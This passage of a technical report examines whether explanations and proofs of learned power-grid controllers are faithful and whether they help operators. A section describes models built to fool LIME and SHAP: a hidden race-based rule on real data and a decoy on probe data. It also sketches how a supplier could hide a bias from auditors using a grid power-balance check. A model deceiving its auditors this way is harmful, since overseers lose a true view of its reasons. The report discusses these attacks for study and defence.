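| Flow from bus 2 to bus 3 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| Consumption at bus 3 | 600 | 1,050 | 600 |

In the artificial state, bus 1 sends out 550 megawatts while its plant supplies 300, and bus 3 receives 850 but uses 600. No grid can do this, so a policy's training in a simulator never included such a state or determined how the policy would respond to it. The attribution may therefore depend on behaviour that is irrelevant to real operation.

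An explanation method that avoids impossible states cannot distinguish two controllers that differ only in those states. Suppose the line's limit is 500 megawatts, and both controllers act when they calculate that the line's loading, as a fraction of that limit, exceeds 1. One reads the meter and computes *F*₁₃/500. The other ignores the meter and computes (⅔*P*₁ + ⅓*P*₂)/500. Both results rise from 0.60 in the reference state to 1.10 now, and the controllers agree in every state that can occur. SHAP with artificial states can distinguish them. For the first controller, it attributes the whole 0.50 increase to the meter. For the second, it attributes 0.40 to the plant at bus 1 and 0.10 to the plant at bus 2.

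If SHAP uses only possible states, it assigns the two controllers identical shares because their outputs are identical in all of those states. The second controller's explanation then credits a meter that the controller never reads. This matters because, if that meter stuck at 300, the first controller would do nothing about the overload, while the second would still act.

The right test therefore depends on what a company wants to know. To find out which sensor faults could mislead a controller, engineers should alter readings one at a time, even though the resulting states are physically inconsistent. To find out what change on the grid would alter a decision, they should change something that determines the flows, such as a plant's output, and recalculate them. Cutting both the output of the plant at bus 1 and consumption by 75 megawatts lowers *F*₁₃ to 500, but it also changes the other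 two flows, so engineers cannot attribute the new decision to *F*₁₃ alone.

### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

A dishonest supplier could exploit the artificial states. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that used one rule on realistic data and another on the altered data that explanation methods generate:

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks real, and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise

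The hidden rule *f* decided purely by race or gender. The decoy rule *ψ* used an innocuous input. A separate classifier, trained on real and altered examples, decided which rule to apply. The first two columns of figures show how often the decoy successfully drew the explanation away from the true input:

| Data | LIME | SHAP | Decisions that still followed the hidden rule (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
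| COMPAS reoffending scores | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The last column shows that the version built against SHAP did not always follow the hidden rule, because it mistook some real cases for artificial ones and applied the decoy to them. The LIME version followed the rule every time. SHAP was also harder to fool when the attack used two decoy inputs, which succeeded in about 70% of cases. *SHLIME* (2025) is one of the later papers on defences.

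The attack could be easier on a grid. Slack and colleagues had to train a classifier to recognise altered data, whereas on the three-bus grid a program could check whether the power entering each bus equals the power leaving it. In the artificial state above, the mismatch at bus 1 is 250 megawatts, far more than any ordinary meter error. A supplier could use this check to hide a preference for its customer's power plants. An auditor could defeat this version of the attack by querying the controller only with states from a power-flow calculation.

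### What the impossibility theorems prove

Correctly computed attributions can also mislead. Suppose a policy prefers the busbar move for moderate overloads and paying power plants for severe ones. Its score for the move averages 0.1 in the reference states, peaks at 0.9 when the loading is 1.10, and falls to 0.5 at 1.15. If loading is the only input, its Shapley value at 1.10 is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An operator would naturally conclude that a higher loading would strengthen the case for the move, but the score would actually fall.

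Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved how general this problem is. They considered someone who sees only the attribution and wants to infer how the model responds to nearby changes in an input, for example whether its output would rise or fall. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, so the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average over the reference states.
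- The method is linear, so if a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect.
- The input varies continuously, and some reference values lie outside the range of nearby changes.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way nearby and follow simple piecewise linear rules elsewhere, as moderately large neural networks can.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. Under all four, any test based on the attribution satisfies

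specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. Random guessing does equally well. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the present state and adjusts their behaviour far from it so that both have the same attribution.

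Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces such models, using ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables of measurements and three of them images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but also failed in many cases.

SHAP divides up the difference from a reference and isn't meant to predict the effect of a small change, so the 0.8 in the busbar example is correct. But that doesn't help an operator who sees the number without that explanation. The theorem also doesn't apply to simple cases. For a linear model, the methods do identify the effect of each input, and plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes.

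Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and querying the model repeatedly. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a policy's score changes by at least *ε* when an input moves by up to *δ*, and the score can change by at most *L* per unit of input. With *n* random queries, the chance of detecting a sensitive policy is

1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

For *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five queries give 92%. When ten inputs vary independently, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. The physical laws that complicate attribution help here, because an engineer can vary one real cause, such as wind output, and use a power-flow calculation to determine the other measurements. A plot of the controller's choice at 20 levels of wind would show how that choice changes with wind, which a Shapley value can't show.

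Correlated inputs also make rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that when inputs are collinear, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every input. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, the model from one training run may rely mainly on the first and the model from another on the second, so a faithful ranking has to change between runs. A computer has checked the proof. A survey found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

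Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting inputs as tied when the average can't separate them. For a forecasting model that a company retrains every day, as ERCOT does, this would show which inputs consistently matter. But an investigator needs an explanation of the one controller that was running. The average could show a tie between two meters even though that controller relied on only one of them.

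### When a language model writes the explanation

Turning an attribution into text adds another step that can go wrong. If the attribution identifies the right measurement in 80% of cases, the text describes the attribution correctly in 95%, and the errors are independent, then both are right in 76% of cases.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain unfavourable predictions about credit, employment and education. Each model received the person's data and the three largest SHAP values. Certain input values led the models to make plausible but false statements. These values were more common in some social groups, so the explanations were less accurate for those groups. A more faithful language model removed this difference. Written explanations of grid controllers could have a similar problem, with good average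 accuracy hiding a type of grid state in which the explanations are regularly wrong.

Results were more favourable in *NEURON* (2026), a clinical study, where the texts mentioned inputs that accounted for 94% of the total SHAP attribution. The texts scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, against 0.56 for raw SHAP values. But a text can mention the right input and still say something false about it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) addresses part of this problem with software that extracts each input's rank, direction of influence and value from the text, compares them with the SHAP table, and sends any errors back for correction.

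Such a check only establishes that the text matches the table. It has to assume that the SHAP table is itself faithful to the model, as *How good is my story?* (2024) states. It also can't test physical claims that aren't in the table, such as XRL-LLM's false statement that bus 24 is downstream of bus 17. The study presents this statement as background knowledge for the language model, so even a comparison with the full prompt might have missed the error. The language model's accuracy score fell from 4.08 to 3.60 out of 5 when it received ten attributions instead of three.

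A control-room display could put the attribution in fixed sentences and label any engineering commentary as the language model's own, so that an operator would know which part came from an analysis of the controller.

### When a surrogate is another controller

Saulières treats surrogates, readable models that imitate an opaque policy, as explanations of that policy. This works only if the surrogate makes the same choices for the same reasons. The two controllers on the three-bus grid agree in every possible state, so by the usual measure each would imitate the other perfectly. But a stuck meter would make them act differently, which would show that neither correctly explains the other.

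Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree fails on both counts as an explanation of its neural teacher, because it sometimes chose different actions and relied mainly on different inputs. (The evidence about inputs comes from permutation importance, which Dmitruka and Freivalds themselves say to interpret cautiously when inputs are correlated.)

Agreement rates can also make a surrogate look better than it is. If a teacher recommends the same action 70% of the time, a surrogate that always recommends that action will agree with it 70% of the time, even though it ignores its inputs. A company that wants to use a surrogate as an explanation should report that baseline, then feed the same altered readings to both models and count how often their decisions change in the same way.

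### Tests on grid and industrial systems

Researchers have run very few faithfulness tests on grid or industrial controllers. *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations* (2024) reports that explanations of such controllers are still mostly missing, so there has been little to test. *Contingency Analyses with Warm Starter using Probabilistic Graphical Model* (2023) reports that general interpretability methods don't formally evaluate whether a model's predictions make physical sense on a grid. It cites one study that compared a network's gradients with power-flow sensitivities, like the ⅔ and ⅓ in the three-bus example. That comparison is a useful check on the model's physics, but it doesn't test an explanation.

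XRL-LLM reports the most direct test on a controller, a physical check of its voltage controller. Changing the load at an input's bus altered the controller's action in 66% of cases, averaged over the three inputs SHAP ranked highest and all load levels. Under critical load, SHAP was better at finding a group of influential inputs than at ordering them. Agreement between its ranking and the observed influence fell from 0.86 under light load to 0.71 under critical load.

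The study doesn't report how often the action changed after a similar adjustment at a low-ranked bus, so 66% is hard to judge. Plain gradients often produce noisy rankings but still scored 46%, which suggests that many load changes alter the action wherever they occur. SHAP's score with critical load was 81% in one experiment and 74% in another, so small differences between methods mean little.

A larger industrial study concerns anomaly detectors, which raise alarms but don't control anything. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, used 67 manipulations of sensors and actuators in two water systems and 89 in a simulated chemical plant. They knew which component had been altered each time and checked whether the explanation ranked it highly. The simplest method ranks components by how far their readings depart from the detector's prediction. Earlier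 work, using a few top-ranked components, had reported success for eight out of ten attacks. Fung and colleagues found that the altered component ranked first in only 24% to 39% of cases for the three neural detectors. SHAP did worse than the simple ranking at the moment of detection.

Timing was one reason. In one attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor shut down part of a water plant, and the detector raised the alarm more than 100 seconds later, after other readings had changed too. SHAP did better when its input covered the start of the manipulation, and combining several methods worked best. Small manipulations of actuators with a few fixed settings were the hardest to trace, which is discouraging for grids, where circuit breakers and busbar couplers are either open or closed.

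These results measure whether an explanation identifies the cause of a problem in the plant, which isn't quite the same as faithfulness. A detector might have responded to a pump downstream of the altered sensor, and a faithful explanation would then identify the pump. A grid company could remove this ambiguity in its simulator by changing only one reading. If the controller's action changes, that reading must be the cause, and engineers can count how often the explanation identifies it.

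## Do explanations improve operators' decisions?

An explanation can accurately describe what a controller computed without improving the operator's decision. The operator might misread it, ignore it, or accept the recommendation just because it comes with an explanation. Experiments with people can show which of these happens, but the results depend heavily on what the researchers measure.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

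Researchers measure at least four different outcomes:

- **Stated trust:** what people say about the machine in a questionnaire.
- **Understanding:** whether they can predict what the machine would do in another situation.
- **Agreement:** how often they accept its recommendations.
- **Decision quality:** whether the action they finally choose is a good one.

Explanations can make a model's help seem more useful without improving people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people questions from the US law-school admission test, along with answers suggested by a language model. Of the participants who saw written explanations, 63% rated the model's help as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the model's confidence in its answers. Both groups answered about equally well.

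Agreement can be misleading too. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are bad. Explanations make operators more willing to accept its advice, whether good or bad (the numbers are invented):

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted, out of 900 | 810 | 855 |
| Bad recommendations accepted, out of 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Agreement with the controller | 85% | 91.5% |
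| Right decisions overall | 87% | 89.5% |

Operators' agreement with the recommendations and their overall accuracy both rise, but they also carry out 20 more bad actions. Accepting a bad busbar move could overload a line, while rejecting a good one might cost the company some money for redispatch. A trial therefore has to include wrong recommendations and count how many of them operators accept. The evaluation of GridOptions by Viebahn and colleagues included no wrong recommendations.

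### How operators stop checking

Under the EU AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should stay alert to automation bias. An operator with this bias might carry out a recommended busbar move even though another screen shows that it would overload a neighbouring line, or might overlook an overload because the software raised no alarm.

NERC's 2024 white paper describes how operators can drift from checking each recommendation to accepting recommendations unchecked. Even conscientious operators can do this. If a tool is wrong once in 200 recommendations and each check takes four minutes, an operator spends more than 13 hours checking for every error found. A colleague who skips the checks may appear equally competent for weeks. If a better display cut each check to 20 seconds, finding one error would take a little over an hour.

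People who stop checking can also lose situational awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what the grid is doing and where it is heading. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) argues that recommender software makes this more likely, because it gathers and analyses the information and leaves the person to approve the result. If the software fails, the operator has to work out the state of the grid while the overload continues.

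Automation whose activity is hidden makes this worse. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) discuss the Boeing 737 MAX 8 accidents. The aircraft had an automatic flight-control function that its developers deliberately made invisible to pilots.

Explanations could help by drawing an operator's attention to the lines that matter. They could also speed up the drift NERC describes if every recommendation comes with reasons that look convincing.

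### Explanations can persuade people to accept bad advice

Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 people recruited online. Besides the law-school questions, participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. Earlier studies had often reported that explanations improved performance, but in those studies the AI alone did better than people did with or without its help, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their results. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% with help, while the AI alone managed 87%.

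Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlights on the words that LIME identified as most influential were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On both the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the suggested answer improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

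The book reviews were an exception. Explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI misjudged a review. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, so they may have become suspicious because the AI's mistakes were obvious.

Another version also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Similarly, an operator who rejects a doubtful busbar move still has to find a better action.

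This suggests that a grid company should try showing operators a confidence figure before paying for explanations. But the figure has to match how often the controller is right. The language model's own confidence figures were poor, and Bansal and colleagues corrected them using examples with known answers. A topology controller may have few such examples for the rare grid states in which its confidence matters most.

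Explanations had a similar effect in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), an experiment on finding faults. AI support helped when it was right, and harmed performance or made no difference when it was wrong. People showed little sign of relying on the AI too much, possibly because it made enough mistakes to keep them careful. They might have checked a more reliable tool less.

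The largest summary of the evidence looks more favourable to explanations at first. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences in standard deviations, so that they could compare tasks with different scoring:

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
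|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

People improved more over working alone when the AI's advice came with explanations. But if the AI is better than the person, explanations can produce a gain just by persuading people to follow it, which is the same weakness Bansal and colleagues found in earlier studies. Vaccaro and colleagues also call the finding exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from those without in other ways.

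The table's second row is based on only 171 results, but an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found a similar pattern in 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Adding a person to a good controller therefore does not necessarily improve decisions. A company should measure the controller's performance both alone and with operators. In the newer analysis, people and AI did better relative to the stronger partner when they divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks.

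### Making the check cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations reduced overreliance under some conditions. In the study's account, people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. When a task was hard to do alone, people given explanations used them and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and relied on the AI too much. A bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

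This helps explain why highlighted words did so little for Bansal's participants, who still had to read the whole review to find out whether the AI was right. A list of influential inputs has the same problem in a control room. But if a display shows which line would overload after the loss of a neighbouring one, the operator can check that prediction with a single power-flow calculation.

Srivastava and colleagues tried giving people more information about the situation before they saw the AI's advice. In two online studies with 90 people each, participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Some first looked at the positions of navigation satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry. Every participant then examined a proposed trajectory and recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI was always right in one study and 60% of the time in the other.

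Participants who had seen the background information made better decisions and were better at recognising when the AI was likely to be wrong. However, the result doesn't show that the order of information matters, because the comparison group never saw the background information. Each study also had six groups of only about 15 people, who had no time limit. But the approach would be easy to test for day-ahead planning, where an operator could review the overloads and choose a provisional action before seeing the controller's.

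### Experiments in control-room simulators

The experiments most relevant to a grid company use trained people in realistic simulators. Researchers in this field use "transparency" for displays that show operators what automation is doing, why, and with what effect.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. In two of them, crews performed better when the displays showed the activity of automation attached to individual components, such as interlocks (which block unsafe combinations of settings) and protection systems. In the third, software took over the plant's operating procedures, and a separate display showing what it was doing brought no comparable benefit.

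The component-level automation is similar to a grid device that regulates the voltage at one substation. A learned controller that plans and carries out a series of switching actions is closer to the procedure software, so the unsuccessful experiment is probably the better guide. It is a good reason not to assume that an approach that helps with a single device will also help with a controller that makes plans. But it doesn't show that transparency did any harm, and a different display might have worked.

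Other experiments on transparency have been more encouraging. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes studies in which people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. Control rooms need operators to do both, which Bansal's participants did not do consistently. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also found that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately, but letting them choose how much to see brought no further gain.

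Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe found less consistent results when they reviewed tests of a US military scheme for designing transparent displays. Performance improved only sometimes as the scheme predicted, and effects on situational awareness were small or absent. They note that displays supposedly built to the same scheme showed different information. Because transparent displays can combine reasons with predicted effects, a successful experiment may not show which of the two helped.

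There is little direct evidence from power grids. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) tested a neural network that recommends how to prepare for the loss of a line or power plant. The only participant was an engineer with control-room experience, working in a simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Each trial lasted about ten minutes, and the engineer did every scenario once with the tool and once without. The tool did not significantly change completion time or the number of actions.

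The engineer often ignored the recommendations, which departed from usual operating practice and identified equipment by bus numbers, although operators think in substation names. Using those names would probably have helped more than explaining the neural network. Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that better transparency may not be enough to build trust, and that developers should also improve the tool's performance.

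In *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023) tested a recommender of this kind with operations engineering staff on a simulated 118-bus grid. They gave each solution a penalty for the cost and risk of its adjustments. People using the tool did better than the tool alone in 83% of scenarios. They matched or beat a person working without it in only 57% and did worse in the other 43%. People clearly improved on the tool's suggestions, but it is much less clear that using the tool improved their decisions.

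Results from other process industries are more positive. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 participants handle a series of faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The AI support reduced perceived workload and improved situational awareness. Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier nuclear experiment with 32 graduate students, in which a support system reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. Both experiments compared a complete support system with no support, so they are evidence that decision support can help, but they don't show whether explanations contribute to the benefit.

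### From simple tasks to an emergency

Bansal's participants took about 17 seconds to judge a review and earned five cents for each correct answer. Grid operators have years of training, work in teams and face serious consequences if they are wrong. They will recognise many mistakes that a layperson would miss. In the book-review task, explanations helped people who could already see the error, so that task may be a better guide than the other two to how explanations affect operators during routine congestion.

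Experts may also have the opposite problem from laypeople and trust a tool too little. The engineer at PNNL did, and so did the Swiss operators who at first hardly used their balancing software. Explanations that increase acceptance could help people like them, provided the tool is good enough to justify more trust.

Experts lose some of their advantage in an emergency. The grid may be in a state that nobody on shift has seen before, several alarms need attention at once, and there may be no time for a four-minute check. If the cost-benefit account of overreliance is right, people will check less under these conditions, but laboratory studies without a time limit cannot show how much less.

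Other findings about automation may not transfer to control rooms either. In a review of many experiments, more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for this trade-off with licensed nuclear crews and say the evidence for it appears weak in complex work. Explanations can probably persuade professionals to accept bad advice at times, since this effect has appeared in several tasks, but the percentages from laypeople are not a sound basis for predicting how often it would happen in a control room.

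### A trial for a grid control room

A grid company that wants to know whether explanations improve decisions could run the following trial in its training simulator. Every operator would see the controller's recommendation and its confidence, with one of four displays:

| | Without feature attribution | With feature attribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Without consequences** | Recommendation only | The three most influential inputs |
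| **With consequences** | Predicted loadings, N-1 results and alternatives | Both |

This design separates the effect of reasons from the effect of consequences. Engineers should first test whether the attributions are faithful, because otherwise a poor result might only mean that the explanations were wrong.

Each operator would handle 48 overloads, 12 with each display. Half would allow ten minutes and nothing else to do, and half would allow five minutes with other alarms sounding. Each overload should appear equally often with each display, and different operators should use the displays in different orders. In every set of 12, three recommendations would be wrong:

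- **A broken N-1 rule.** The move clears the overload, but the loss of another line would cause a new one. The display of consequences should reveal this.
- **A stuck meter.** The controller and the power-flow calculation both use a false reading. The predicted loadings would repeat the error, but the attribution might lead the operator to check that meter.
- **A maintenance crew.** People are working beside the line that would take the extra flow. Neither display mentions them, so the operator has to remember the shift briefing.

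The main outcome would be the share of wrong recommendations that operators carry out. The trial should also count the good ones they reject. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) offers other useful measures: completion time, a penalty for the size and number of the operator's interventions, and a penalty for any limits the grid still exceeds. It also includes a questionnaire on trust and uses heart-rate variability to estimate mental workload.

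The trainer could measure situational awareness by asking operators about the grid during the exercise, as PNNL has done in simulator training with four utilities. To test their understanding of the controller, the trainer could ask what it would recommend after a stated change in the grid. Each operator should also solve a few overloads without the controller, and engineers should run each of its recommendations in the simulator without an operator. The company could then compare how the operator and controller perform together with how each performs alone.

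Suppose operators carry out 40% of wrong recommendations without attributions, and the company wants to detect a fall to 25%. The number of operators it needs is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

*δ* is the difference to detect, 0.15, and *σ*² is the variance of that difference across operators. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Each operator sees six wrong recommendations with attributions and six without, so chance contributes (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 6, or about 0.071, to *σ*². Adding 0.023 for real differences in how operators respond gives *σ*² = 0.094 and *n* = 33. A 90% chance of detection would take 44 operators, and recruiting 48 would allow for a few dropouts.

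The same trial could measure the effect of showing consequences. A company would need about 58 operators to test whether attributions still help once the consequences are on the screen, or 77 for a 90% chance of detecting an effect. It would need that many because the comparison uses only three wrong recommendations per display.

Even 48 operators may be hard to find. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators* describes the same difficulty with licensed nuclear operators and used 23 students instead. Students could help test the simulator, but they lack the experience the trial is meant to study. Former operators would be better substitutes, and the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, already includes them in its experiments. PNNL encourages utilities to take part in its training by offering credit hours towards NERC certification, and the same incentive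 could also work for a trial.

This trial would not measure the habit of pressing the button, because a quarter of the recommendations are wrong and operators would soon become suspicious. To study habit, a company would have to let operators use a reliable tool for weeks and then insert a single error during simulator training. Each operator would provide only one result, so detecting the same fall from 40% to 25% would take about 150 operators in each of two groups. Several grid companies would probably have to pool their operators.

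## What a proof and an explanation each leave open

A proof about a controller's limits and an explanation of one of its decisions support different claims, and each leaves open most of what the other covers:

| | Proof that a limit holds | Explanation of a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a claim | The voltage stays between 0.95 and 1.05 | The controller acted because the voltage was low |
| Cases covered | Every state in a stated set | Usually one |
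| Assumptions | An accurate grid model and accurate measurements | Suitable reference states and a faithful method |
| Main audience | Engineers and regulators who approve the controller | Design reviewers and investigators, sometimes operators |
| Typical failure | The limit breaks in a situation the assumptions left out | People believe a wrong reason and fix the wrong thing |

Operators can often see when a proof no longer applies, because a meter shows the voltage is too high, but no instrument measures a controller's reasons, so a false explanation can go unnoticed for years.

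### When the grid responds differently

The small voltage controller verified by hand in the section on enforcing limits takes the action *a* = 2(1 − *x*) at voltage *x*, and the next voltage is *x* + 0.3*a*. The proof that the voltage stays between 0.95 and 1.05 depends on the value 0.3, which represents how strongly the grid responds to the controller.

Suppose the company has since taken some lines out of service and the true response is now 1.5. At a voltage of 0.95, the controller still takes the action 0.1, but the voltage rises to 0.95 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.10. The controller's next correction lowers it to 0.80, and the one after that raises it to 1.40. The proof contains no mistake, but it no longer applies to this grid.

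The attribution hasn't changed either. Relative to a reference voltage of 1.00, it still assigns the whole action of 0.1 to low voltage, however the grid responds. This is correct, but it doesn't show an engineer that the action is now far too strong. The attribution describes only the controller, and the fault lies in how the controller and the grid interact.

Engineers can make the proof less fragile by covering a range of responses. With a response of *k*, the deviation from 1 changes at each step according to

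*x*ₜ₊₁ − 1 = (1 − 2*k*)(*x*ₜ − 1)

The deviation never grows if *k* lies between 0 and 1, so the proof holds for all those responses. Software can estimate *k* during operation by dividing the change in voltage by the action. In the example, 0.15 / 0.1 gives 1.5 after a single step. By then the voltage has broken its limit, so a company would want an alarm at a lower value, such as 0.8, to catch an upward drift in *k*.

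Voltage became too sensitive in a similar way before the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the Spanish energy companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, describes strong reactions to changes in generation, to cross-border flows and to the operators' own actions. At one point the voltage changed by about 45 kilovolts in five minutes, or 11% of its nominal 400 kilovolts. EPRI also describes the 2023 blackout in Brazil, where the system operator did not know the risk it was running because models of wind and solar plants were inaccurate. Checks against those models could have passed until the first line tripped. Other lines then tripped, and about 30 million people lost power.

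### When every limit holds and the action is still wrong

A second hypothetical controller is allowed to disconnect consumers, which engineers call load shedding, to raise a low voltage. At 6 p.m. the voltage is 0.98 and would stay there without intervention, but the controller disconnects 20 megawatts of consumers and the voltage rises to 0.99. Both values are within limits, so a proof about voltage remains sound, and a shield that checks only voltage would allow the action.

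The log shows that people lost power, and a simulation without the disconnection shows that the outage was unnecessary. To find out why it happened, an engineer replays the decision and changes one input at a time. With the voltage raised to 1.00, the controller still disconnects the consumers, so replacing a voltage meter suspected of being faulty would not have helped. With the clock set to 3 p.m., the controller does nothing. The policy has apparently learned to associate the evening with a collapse, perhaps because its simulator always produced one then. The engineer can now predict that the same thing will happen tomorrow, correct the simulator and retrain the policy.

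The company can then use the finding to set a new limit that lets the controller disconnect consumers only if the voltage would otherwise fall below 0.95. A shield can enforce this limit without reference to the policy's reasons.

Some generators in Spain may have disconnected needlessly on the day of the blackout. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the first major loss began when overvoltage protection tripped a transformer near Granada, although the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, well below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. *Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026) cites Bialek's finding that some protection was set too low and tripped unnecessarily. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, reports that many settings diverged from the rules or did not suit the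 grid's needs.

A relay can trip correctly even if the trip seems wrong based on the voltage on the 400-kilovolt side. EPRI explains that a fast voltage change on that side can raise the voltage on the 220-kilovolt side, because transformers typically start to adjust only after 10 to 60 seconds. To judge a trip, an investigator therefore needs both the relay's setting and the voltage it measured. These relays follow a simple threshold, so explaining them doesn't require feature attribution.

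### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the European grid. Such oscillations are harmless if they die away quickly. Engineers call the rate of decay damping. Spanish operators reduced exports to France and switched 11 lines into service. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) shows that damping of the first oscillation rose from near zero to about 6%, and damping of the second rose to about 4%. The extra lines also raised the voltage, which was already a problem.

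If a learned controller had switched in those lines with a proof that damping would exceed 3% and the voltage would stay below 435 kilovolts, the proof might well have held. ENTSO-E says the voltage was still within its operational range after these measures. But the proof did not cover whether enough room remained for the next voltage rise. An explanation that the controller switched in the lines because damping was close to zero would also have seemed adequate.

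A design reviewer would have been more likely to notice the gap by studying the whole policy. If raising the voltage in the simulator from 410 to 434 kilovolts never changed the controller's choice of lines, the policy was ignoring a side effect that mattered. The reviewer still has to think of varying the voltage, so this method depends on people who know the grid.

Experts also disagree about whether the switching was a good choice. EPRI estimates that damping was close to zero during the oscillations and takes that as a sign that the measures were relatively ineffective. It argues that starting up suitable generators usually works better, and that hydropower plants are often used for this elsewhere. The two sets of estimates may be compatible, because damping could have been poor during each oscillation and recovered towards its end. Either way, a check against limits can't show which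 action was best.

Two other requirements were also met that day, but they did not prevent the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish system operator, reports that the grid had more inertia than ENTSO-E recommends. (Inertia is the resistance of heavy spinning machines to changes in frequency.) The failure came from voltage. Automatic load shedding then started in both countries, but it could not stop a collapse that overvoltage had caused. EPRI warns that disconnecting consumers tends to push the voltage higher. A company could have proved that its load shedding worked exactly as specified, and the blackout could still have happened.

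### States and measurements outside the assumptions

A proof for loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, the range that Giraud and colleagues used, does not cover a cold evening when load reaches 105%. The limits may still hold then, but nobody has shown that they do. The system therefore needs a check that its present state is among those the proof covers, and a rule for what happens when it isn't.

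The set can also go out of date within minutes. Control rooms typically rerun their analysis of possible failures every 5, 10 or 15 minutes, according to EPRI. In one ten-minute period on the day of the blackout, Spanish operators switched out 17 shunt reactors (devices that lower the voltage), switched in five lines and twice changed the settings of direct-current links, so any earlier analysis no longer described the grid.

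Explanation methods have no built-in boundary of this kind. KernelSHAP will produce shares for a state that was absent from the policy's training, and the display will look the same as for a familiar state. A warning that the state is unfamiliar has to come from a separate check, which both methods could use.

A faulty meter can also stop the proof from applying to the real grid. Suppose the true voltage is 1.03 but the meter reads 0.95. The controller takes the action 0.1, which, with the original response of 0.3, raises the true voltage to 1.06. Even a proof that allowed for meter errors of up to 0.05 would not cover this error of 0.08. An explanation is useful here because it traces the action to a single reading that an engineer can compare with neighbouring meters.

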